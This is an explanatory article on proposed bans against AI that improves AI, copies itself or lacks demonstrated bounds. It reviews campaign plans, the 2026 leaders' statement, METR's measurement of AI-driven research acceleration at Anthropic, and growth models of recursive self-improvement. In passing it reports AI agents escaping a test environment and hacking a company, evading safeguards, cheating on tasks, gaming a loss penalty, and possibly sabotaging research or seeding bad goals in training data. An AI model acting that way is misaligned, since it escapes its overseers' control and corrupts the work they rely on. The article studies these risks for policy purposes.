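# Proposed bans on AI that improves itself, copies itself or has no demonstrated bounds

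## What the three bans are and who has proposed them

Several plans for restricting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would ban the same three things: AI that develops better AI; AI that copies itself or keeps running after people have stopped supervising it; and AI whose developer cannot state what the system will not do and give evidence for the claim. Scientists and campaigners proposed these bans from 2024 on, usually as part of larger plans to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In 2026 legislators, a senior UN official and at least one AI company took up the first ban, mostly in milder forms, while the other two received much less attention.

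### Weights, instances and agents

A modern AI system begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, software gives the function examples or tasks, measures how far its output is from what the developer wants, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of data produces a useful model, and the final numbers are called its weights. No engineer writes the weights by hand. Because no one can yet tell from them what the model will do in a situation it has never encountered, some people want developers to demonstrate bounds.

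The weights are also a file, so anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance. A company may run thousands of instances at once, and shutting one down doesn't affect the others.

On its own, a model only takes in text or images and returns text or images. To make it act, engineers put it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that holds the prompts, a memory, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a loop that feeds each result back to the model. A model inside a scaffold is an agent, and it can take hundreds of steps toward a task. An agent with a command line and access to a company's training computers can do AI research, and if it had the weights file and a rented server, it could, in principle, start another copy of itself.

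Companies use their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) internally before releasing them to the public, often for AI research. This is usually called internal deployment. A rule that takes effect only at public release would miss most of the activity that the first ban concerns.

### How the bans fit together

All three bans address the fear that people could lose the ability to correct or stop a system they have built. Each would block a different way this could happen.

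A ban on AI improving AI slows the pace of change enough for safety tests to remain useful. Without it, a model that a regulator has tested thoroughly and approved could do most of the work of building its successor, which could then build another, and the test results would soon describe a system that nobody uses. The ban on self-copying helps keep shutdown orders effective. If tests find a serious fault, the developer can fully shut the model down only if it knows where every instance is. Neither ban helps with a system that doesn't copy itself or do AI research but causes harm that no one had thought to test for. The requirement to show bounds is meant for that case. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must give reasons for confidence in the system before running it, so the regulator need not wait for evidence of danger.

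The third rule could in theory replace the other two, since a developer who had to prove that a model was safe would have to prove, among other things, that it would not copy itself. But the methods for such proofs are immature, and with a short list of forbidden conduct, developers at least know what they have to prove.

### ControlAI's plan and its regulator brief

ControlAI, a campaign group, published the fullest early statement of the three bans, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. In the first of the plan's three phases, Phase 0 ("Safety"), countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 ("Stability") would add international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not undo the national rules. Phase 2 ("Flourishing") would use the time gained to develop AI that is safe by design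 and a science of intelligence, including ways of measuring it. The prohibitions are four conditions in Phase 0: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps AI below superhuman level.

On the forum where ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path*, one commenter thought the plan would be better without its first condition, because it dealt with few dangers that the other three did not already cover and would prove either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the policy applied only to "found systems", roughly AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and did not affect most software. Another commenter doubted that governments could hold back better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. This is a harder problem for the plan, because better algorithms let a developer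 get the same capability from less hardware. A third checked the factual claims in the introduction and judged about half of them properly supported, though he suspected that some of the rest were true anyway. The plan also faces a political difficulty, because ControlAI wants regulators with real independence from politicians, while any treaty that included China would have to work with agencies that answer to Party-led ministries.

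ControlAI then turned the plan into policy briefs for individual countries and draft bills for Britain and the United States, which it describes in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. By its own count, more than 20 British parliamentarians from several parties, over a third of those it had briefed, backed the campaign in under three months. They supported binding rules on the most powerful AI in general, which doesn't necessarily mean they support each prohibition.

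The brief that spells out the prohibitions is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which is undated. ControlAI proposes there to convert the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into independent regulators, with three kinds of licence to grant:

- A training licence for any developer whose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model.
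- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 such operations per second. Holders would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model, with automatic approval where the new product brings no significant gain in capability.

The second threshold is low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to reach it, and a data centre at the threshold would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete one training run of 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover a great many operators who could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

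ControlAI's scheme contains four prohibitions, which only partly match the three bans. They apply to everyone, including developers whose models fall below the licensing thresholds. A developer who broke one could lose its licences, have its systems deleted by the regulator, and face criminal prosecution.

"No AIs Improving AIs" is a very broad form of the self-improvement ban. It forbids any AI system from building or improving other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" leaves unclear whether the ban covers AI help with AI software that people wrote by hand.

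"No Unbounded AIs" requires developers to show that a system has bounds. ControlAI treats a system as unbounded if it has no safety case, meaning a robust argument for why the AI will not use "the capabilities of concern". The rule is narrower than its name suggests, because the developer has to argue only that the system will not use the listed capabilities, not predict everything it will do. Someone has to write that list before the rule can be applied.

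ControlAI's overview of the regulator's mandate lists "unauthorised replication" next to breakout and self-improvement, but its detailed prohibitions contain no entry for replication. The nearest is "No Environmental Breakout", under which AI systems must not be able to escape their designated environments. That entry also lets the regulator forbid access to outside systems and networks, even authorised access, if it considers the extent of the access unsafe. An agent that sends its own weights to an outside server has both escaped and copied itself. But an agent could also start extra instances inside the data centre where it belongs, or break into another company's network without copying anything. In July 2026, according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face,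 a company that hosts AI software. That was a breakout whether or not any agent copied itself. A legislator who wanted to outlaw replication would therefore do better to write a separate clause.

The remaining prohibition, "No Superintelligent AIs", bans the outcome that the others are meant to prevent. ControlAI describes automated AI research and hacking as "precursors" of superintelligence, and banning precursors lets a regulator act earlier. The group defines superintelligence inconsistently. Its campaign plan uses the term for systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, whereas the brief proposes banning systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, a far lower threshold.

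### From three bans to one

Others proposed similar restrictions before ControlAI. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a list of red lines in Beijing. One ruled out AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Other campaigners proposed limits on the end product instead. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued for closing "the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking).

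The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, was wider and vaguer. Its backers wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and their concerns ranged from engineered pandemics and mass unemployment to the loss of human control. In the press release, they cited the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents and asked for enforced prohibitions on specific uses and behaviours. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have since supported the call, probably partly because it left governments to choose the red lines.

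A year later, on 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and South Africa and the President of the European Commission. They declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with access for independent evaluators, and asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

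The leaders' statement contains none of the three bans. The Hindustan Times (2026), in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, pointed out that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. The Straits Times added that the leaders did not outright suggest slowing AI down. A future institution could make self-improvement one of its thresholds, but the statement does not commit the leaders to that.

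Three campaigning organisations tried to fill this gap within days. On 24 September, AI Safety Connect published its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with The Future Society and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn. The organisations welcomed the leaders' call, which more than 27 heads of state and government had backed by then. Their main demand was to limit RSI "until it can be done safely". Companies currently set their own limits and judge whether they have met them, using their own measurements. The signatories want governments to use those limits as a starting point for a common threshold that independent bodies can verify.

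Four days later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had also signed that statement, published its own reply to the leaders, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Brakel called the leaders' proposals "excellent first steps". He also wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until the research to make it safe exists, and to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement including both China and the United States. He warned governments against shielding AI companies from liability. Both he and AI Safety Connect cite Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had already urged such a limit on self-improvement.

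The choice of self-improvement is a little surprising, because the leaders mention recent incidents in which AI systems got round test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those are failures of containment, and they would support a rule on breakout or on demonstrated bounds at least as well. AI Safety Connect and its partners argue instead that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that AI that improves itself would widen the gap. The companies had also begun to warn about self-improvement, which gave campaigners an opportunity. The economist Noah Smith published *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an essay by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, on his widely read blog. In his introduction, he called its question the biggest in the debate over whether to slow AI down.

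The civil-society statement does not mention replication. It keeps part of the bounds requirement, because AI Safety Connect and its partners want an authority that makes developers demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even when those systems are deployed internally. ControlAI wanted to prohibit AI that improves AI, while the 2026 campaigners want to limit it temporarily. A temporary limit is easier to agree to, but it needs a threshold and a test for when safety has been achieved, and neither group of campaigners has supplied them yet.

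Two bills in the US Congress address AI self-improvement, one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar and the other from Representative Ro Khanna. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a fixed waiting period after training a new model, during which it would not use that model to improve later ones.

| Date | Proposer | Which of the three it covers | Ban or limit | Binding? |
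|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Self-improvement and self-copying without human approval | Red line | No |
| October 2024 | ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | All three, with self-copying under breakout | Ban | No; a plan for binding law |
| Undated, after the Seoul summit of 2024 | ControlAI, regulator brief | All three, plus superintelligence | Ban, with criminal penalties | No; a plan for binding law |
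| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Loss of human control in general | Bans for governments to choose | No; seeks an enforceable agreement |
| 21 September 2026 | Heads of state and government, published by the President of the Republic of Finland | None by name | Neither; testing and oversight | No |
| 24 September 2026 | AI Safety Connect and partners | Self-improvement; a weaker form of the bounds rule | Limit until safe | No; seeks a verified threshold |
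| 28 September 2026 | Brakel, Future of Life Institute | Self-improvement | Immediate limit until research makes it safe | No |
| 2026 | Sanders–Casar and Khanna bills | Self-improvement | Rules in statute | Only if Congress passes them |
| 2026 | Anthropic's waiting period | Self-improvement | Limit, by delay | Not in law |

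## The argument for banning AI that improves AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. People who want to ban self-improving AI have kept his loop but need less to start it, since an AI that was good only at AI research would do. Their argument has five steps:

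1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. More capable systems do it faster, so each improvement helps to produce the next.
3. The loop can then move faster than people can test new models and oversee the work.
4. A flaw in one model can pass to the models it helps to build.
5. Developers should therefore not run the loop until they can control it.

In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and 2018 Turing Award winner, called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News, he argued that AI should not independently develop more capable successors if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. He had also written that month about AI agents that reportedly evaded safeguards, cheated on tasks and coordinated in ways nobody had instructed.

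Bengio's ban would cover only fully autonomous self-improvement, so it is much narrower than ControlAI's, which would forbid any AI from improving another. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet, so his ban wouldn't stop anything either company says it is doing. But even without full autonomy, models may change faster than anyone can test them if AI does most of the work and people only approve the results.

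### How a research loop speeds up or slows down

Good went too far with "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that no explosion has to follow, because ideas may get harder to find as a field advances, or because some input that AI can't supply may run short. They build on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, so that A doubles when half the computing power is enough. Let L be the amount of research effort. The rate at which A improves is then

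L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ measures the returns to research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, while at lower values researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless research effort keeps growing.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's quality lets the same chips do twice as much research. L therefore grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

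The pace of progress depends heavily on the difference between λ and β, as two sets of illustrative values show. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about 3.7 years, compared with five years at a steady pace. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years, which matches Cunningham and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. With λ = 0.35 and the same β, each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take more than eight years if the first again takes six months.

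Nobody knows the true values well. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in the long run, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. The loop in this simple model accelerates if the ratio is above 1. The estimates they collect for yearly software progress start at 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, and go up to ten times. Staff at frontier companies grew two to three times a year and the stock of chips about 3.3 times. If research effort is assumed to triple each year, the ratio is about 0.8 when software improves 2.5 times a year and about 2.1 when it improves ten times. The loop could therefore slow down or accelerate strongly, even before allowing for shortages of other inputs.

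A loop that slows down can still be very fast at first. Suppose AI raises the amount of research effort eightfold, and take the pessimistic values, λ = 0.35 and β = 0.5. The pace of progress immediately doubles, since 8^0.35 is about 2.1. Software must then double seven more times, a 128-fold improvement, before the pace falls back to its original level. The argument for a ban requires only that, for a while, AI improves faster than people can test it, so disproving the intelligence explosion is not enough to refute the argument.

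### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI can clearly do some AI research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes testing this as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could, without telling it how, and it trained a small one from scratch. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, as one would expect with so little computing power, and the test shows little about whether AI can find important new ideas.

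The best evidence on the pace of AI progress inside a frontier company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by assisting human researchers.

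The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving fastest on those.

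A new technique could also raise the pace without any feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the faster pace of late 2025. The case for the loop therefore rests mainly on what has happened since then and on evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public report.

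Anthropic's staff give far higher numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that the company's best model raised their output fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the real figure is lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, informal polls gave an average increase of around twelvefold. METR treats those polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff are right, the growth model predicts some of the gap, because λ is below 1. At λ = 0.35, a twelvefold increase in everyone's research output would speed up progress by a factor of only about 2.4.

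Records of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before coding agents. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that this implies at least a doubling of researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

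### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

Before METR published, Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI had sped up its research were below a doubling. In August, the company said AI had sped up the work a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September, its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a similar report on Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

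Most of the difference from METR's 1.9 has an ordinary explanation. METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to its use of newer, unreleased models. The August statement also covered only the effect of AI, while METR's 1.9 covers every cause of faster progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. So Anthropic's models could have been improving nearly twice as fast as before even though AI had not by itself doubled the pace. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

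The August statement is harder to defend because Anthropic expressed more certainty in public than it had in private, when a small error would decide whether it had reached a limit. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that the company told METR it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

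### Bottlenecks and self-sustaining acceleration

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes fast progress from a feedback loop that sustains itself. It uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. A company could pass 1 before anyone saw its progress accelerate, or progress quickly while below 1, for example by buying more chips. A regulator who waits for visible acceleration may therefore act too late, and one who reacts to any rapid progress may be reacting to something other than the loop.

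Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without further growth in staff or computing power. By their rough calculation, it could if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. That shortfall is considerable, because over ten points 9% compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity and 15% to about four times. They also found evidence that the gain per point was rising, and did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

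Their result is compatible with METR's. AI help can double the pace once without each later improvement adding enough speed to keep the acceleration going, as in the eightfold example above. But they published in September, before METR released its data on Anthropic's newest models, and engineers' reports are weak evidence in either direction.

The loop could stall for lack of computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips, and many would have to wait. The loop could also stall for lack of good data or of human judgement about which questions to study.

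A bottleneck in one part of the work can end a burst of progress even if AI is excellent at the rest. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to almost nothing, the total cost falls by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts", and expect them where AI's work is easy to verify, such as making a model run more efficiently.

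One reply is that a successful AI company can use its revenue to buy more chips. Another is that METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though METR is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on a single year's trend with a wide margin of error, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

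Bottlenecks make an endless explosion doubtful, but they are a weaker argument against a spurt of a year or two, which could be enough to overwhelm safety testing. A spurt might also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at research and programming but barely improving at most economically useful work. That would reduce the effect on the economy much more than the danger. Hacking could well improve too, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked.

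### Whether AI would choose to improve itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) raises a different objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that an AI able to build a more capable successor would have the same reason for caution that people have about advanced AI, since the successor might pursue conflicting goals and be too capable to stop. In his example, an AI told to make paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, which starts to dismantle the first one's hardware. Giving the second AI the same goal as the first doesn't solve the problem. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, they compete for the same materials.

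According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align a successor with its own goals. The danger is an AI that can improve itself before it can recognise the risk. He thinks an AI is more likely to recognise the risk first, since that takes only roughly human intelligence, while even people find alignment hard. He adds that AI systems may be better than people at making and keeping agreements, so they could avoid an arms race among themselves. He predicts that if the choice is left to AIs, progress will pause for a time at about human level.

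Salib's argument is reasonable for an AI that decides for itself whether to build a successor, but today companies make that decision. They direct models to do AI research and can measure whether the work is good. A model acting on the reasons Salib describes would have to refuse the work or sabotage it, and a model that secretly sabotaged its developer's research would itself be out of control. His argument is a reason to think one kind of runaway loop is less likely, but it offers little reassurance about a loop that people run on purpose. Salib does not oppose careful regulation, though he wants regulators to focus more on other dangers.

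### Testing that falls behind and flaws that pass on

METR's work at Anthropic shows how quickly an assessment can become out of date. METR published its review of the company's July models on 5 November, almost four months later. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had completed training runs for two more unreleased models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. METR did examine data on those models in its wider assessment, but the delay would matter more if development sped up further and a thorough review still took months.

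Human oversight may not be enough. Conitzer points out that people could stop understanding the process and still approve each step because the AI argued that it was safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail, who will rarely overrule a computer that has labelled the defendant high-risk. AI could also make testing faster, so the net effect on safety depends on whether people can trust the tests it helps to run.

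The worry about inherited flaws comes from how developers build models. Salib describes programs that learned to play video games under a rule that punished them for losing. Some learned to crash the game just before they lost, which satisfied the rule but defeated its purpose. If a language model has picked up a similar habit and a company uses it to write training tasks for its successor and grade the answers, the model may reward the same kind of cheating, and nobody may notice if it also writes the safety tests.

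The incidents Bengio discussed make this more plausible, since they suggest that current models already have such faults, but they don't show the faults spreading from one model to the next. Researchers can also use a good model to find and remove faults, so a successor might be safer than the model that helped build it. The argument for a ban is strongest where people can no longer check the model's work independently.

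### Uncertainty and the race between developers

Conitzer's own objection is about prediction. In October 2026, at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, he joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions that had little in common. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI, or assurance that it would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

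Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. The loop might fizzle out. It might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers, or AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. Or it might produce AI that sees the world in a way people can't understand. He knows of no good framework for judging which is likely.

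This uncertainty weakens any confident forecast of disaster, including Good's. Conitzer nevertheless concludes that nobody can call recursive self-improvement safe while its risks are so poorly understood, which supports a ban if the burden of proof falls on the developer. But a legislature will struggle to write a ban that lasts only "until it can be controlled" if a room of people who think about the problem can't agree on what control would require.

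A developer may accept all this and still go ahead because a rival will. Conitzer models the choice as a game between two developers. Running the loop brings a benefit of 1 to whoever runs it and expected damage of r to both. If both run it, the total damage depends on whether the risks add up. Two separate accidents could each do harm, but if the technology is bound to end in catastrophe whoever uses it, a second project adds no further risk. The results depend on r:

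| Expected damage, r | If the risks add up | If a second project adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both run the loop and both gain | Both run the loop and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both run it, though both would be better off if neither did | Both run the loop and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither runs it | Neither runs it if each expects the other to refrain; both run it if each expects the other to go ahead |

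The middle case in the first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gains by going ahead whatever the other does, so a ban needs penalties large enough to remove that gain. The last case in the second column is easier to fix. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if the other is lighting candles anyway, the house is already at risk and they may as well enjoy their own. A ban that both sides could verify might be enough in this case, because neither wants to start alone.

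The game counts only the developers' gains and losses. If r is 1/4, both companies gain from running the loop, but other people would share the damage without necessarily sharing the benefit. A government that also counted those people's losses could reasonably prohibit the loop at a level of risk that both companies would accept.

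## Where AI-assisted research ends and prohibited self-improvement begins

Programmers have used software to improve other software for decades, and nobody proposes to ban that. A ban on AI that improves AI therefore has to permit some uses of computers in AI research and forbid others. The proposals, from ControlAI's very broad ban to Bengio's narrow one, differ greatly on which uses to forbid. Aguirre's sensible standard for any such rule, set out in *Keep the Future Human*, is that the definition of prohibited development should be as crisp as possible and that governments should be able to verify and enforce it in practice.

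### Eight cases

The cases below range from research the proposed bans clearly wouldn't cover to work they clearly would. Anthropic has described a similar progression, which according to The Decoder starts with people writing all the code and ends with systems that could train themselves.

1. An optimising compiler. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, and an optimising compiler rearranges those instructions so that they run faster. This can make AI training cheaper. A compiler can even compile its own source code and produce a faster copy of itself, but the faster copy produces the same output, so the gain comes only once.
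2. Automated hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Search software trains many models with different settings and keeps the best one. Unlike a compiler, it compares results and picks a winner, but people still decide which settings it may try and what "best" means.
3. Code completion. A trained model now takes part in the work. It suggests the next few lines of a program, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects them.
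4. AI-written training data. Developers have one model write examples and then train the next model on them. The first model's output now shapes its successor's weights directly, in quantities that nobody can read in full. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that a model with bad goals could plant those goals, or dangerous knowledge, in the data.
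5. AI graders in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is pushed by the training software towards whatever scored well. If another model gives the scores, people no longer judge directly what counts as good behaviour.
6. An agent that runs experiments a person chose. The AI now works through many steps between one human decision and the next. SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In* describes a version of this in research on computer systems. A person states the problem and decides how to measure success, and the AI takes over the cycle of devising a solution, testing it and trying again, which normally takes researchers weeks or months.
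7. An agent that chooses the experiments. A person may still set a broad goal, but the AI decides what to try. Anthropic compared its models' choice of the next step in research sessions with the human researcher's. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.
8. A system that trains its successor with no person involved. Nobody chooses the work, checks it or approves the result.

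People do less at nearly every step, but the AI's influence on the next model grows less evenly. An AI grader that scores millions of answers may affect a successor's behaviour more than an agent that spends a month making the training code run faster. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, relies on AI graders. A strict ban would therefore force developers to abandon methods they already use and prevent new ones.

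The table applies four possible definitions to these cases. "Yes" means that a ban using that definition would cover the case.

| Case | A "found system" does the improving | AI leads a large share of the work | AI causes a large speed-up | No human input or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising compiler | No | No | No, since it isn't AI | No |
| Hyperparameter search | No, unless a trained model directs it | No | No, unless a trained model directs it | No, if approving the whole search is enough |
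| Code completion | Only if its role is "major" | No | Probably not | No |
| AI-written training data | Yes | Depends on how one divides the tasks | Possibly | No, if approving the method is enough |
| AI graders | Yes | Depends on how one divides the tasks | Possibly | No, if approving the method is enough |
| Agent runs chosen experiments | Yes | Often | Possibly | No |
| Agent chooses experiments | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it chooses well | Only if nobody approves the choices |
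| System trains successor alone | Yes | Yes | Probably, but not necessarily | Yes |
| Could a developer escape the ban with a token sign-off? | No | Only if the ban is limited to fully autonomous work | No | Yes |

### "Found systems"

*A Narrow Path* applies its ban to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A language model is a found system because training produces its weights. People write compilers, so a compiler is not a found system, however much it speeds up AI research.

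ControlAI defended this definition in its forum reply, saying it would limit the rule's burden by exempting most software. A reader then asked whether the definition would cover nearly every useful AI system at the time, including ChatGPT, since their weights all come from optimisation. The reader thought the rule would still be fairly onerous if it did.

Both were right, because found systems are a small part of all software but include practically every AI model that could help with AI research. The exemption helps a bank or a games studio but does little for an AI company whose models write most of its code. The definition also has to apply to the system that does the improving, because the system being improved is a found system in all eight cases, including the compiler case.

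The plan narrows the ban further by forbidding AI only from having "a major role" in improving AI. For example, a coding assistant may correct typing errors or write trivial functions, but a language model may not train itself by optimising its own parameters. The blogger starship006 (2024) argued that any boundary between major and minor contributions would be either too restrictive to put into practice or too weak to be useful. He would call a short piece of code that runs a hyperparameter search trivial, though its purpose is to make a model better. Many programmers also have an assistant draft functions they could have written themselves, then edit the drafts. The assistant contributes only speed, and the plan does not say how much speed would make its role major.

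Some software is hard to classify even by origin. *PolicySmith* describes a system in which a language model writes many versions of a small program and an automated search keeps the ones that work best. In web caching, which means deciding which files a server should keep close at hand, the system found rules that outperformed established ones on standard test data. No person wrote the winning program, but it is ordinary code that an engineer can read. An AI company could look for faster training code in the same way. A legislator could exempt code that people can read, but that would help only if somebody read it.

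This definition depends only on what kind of system did the work, so a manager cannot exempt the work by signing off on it. That makes the definition hard to evade, but it would also stop developers from using AI-written data and AI graders, even where people supervise both closely. A legislature is unlikely to accept that without strong evidence that those practices are dangerous in themselves.

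### AI's share of the work

A legislator could replace "major" with a percentage. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives the kind of number such a law would need, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Anthropic wanted the public, outside evaluators and governments to see how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its Claude models were doing, and was not proposing a legal limit.

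The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, much as economists divide ordinary jobs. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for looking things up or polishing a write-up.
- 2: AI assists. It speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything.
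- 3: AI collaborates. It does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together.
- 4: AI leads. It completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- 5: AI is autonomous, with little or no human involvement.

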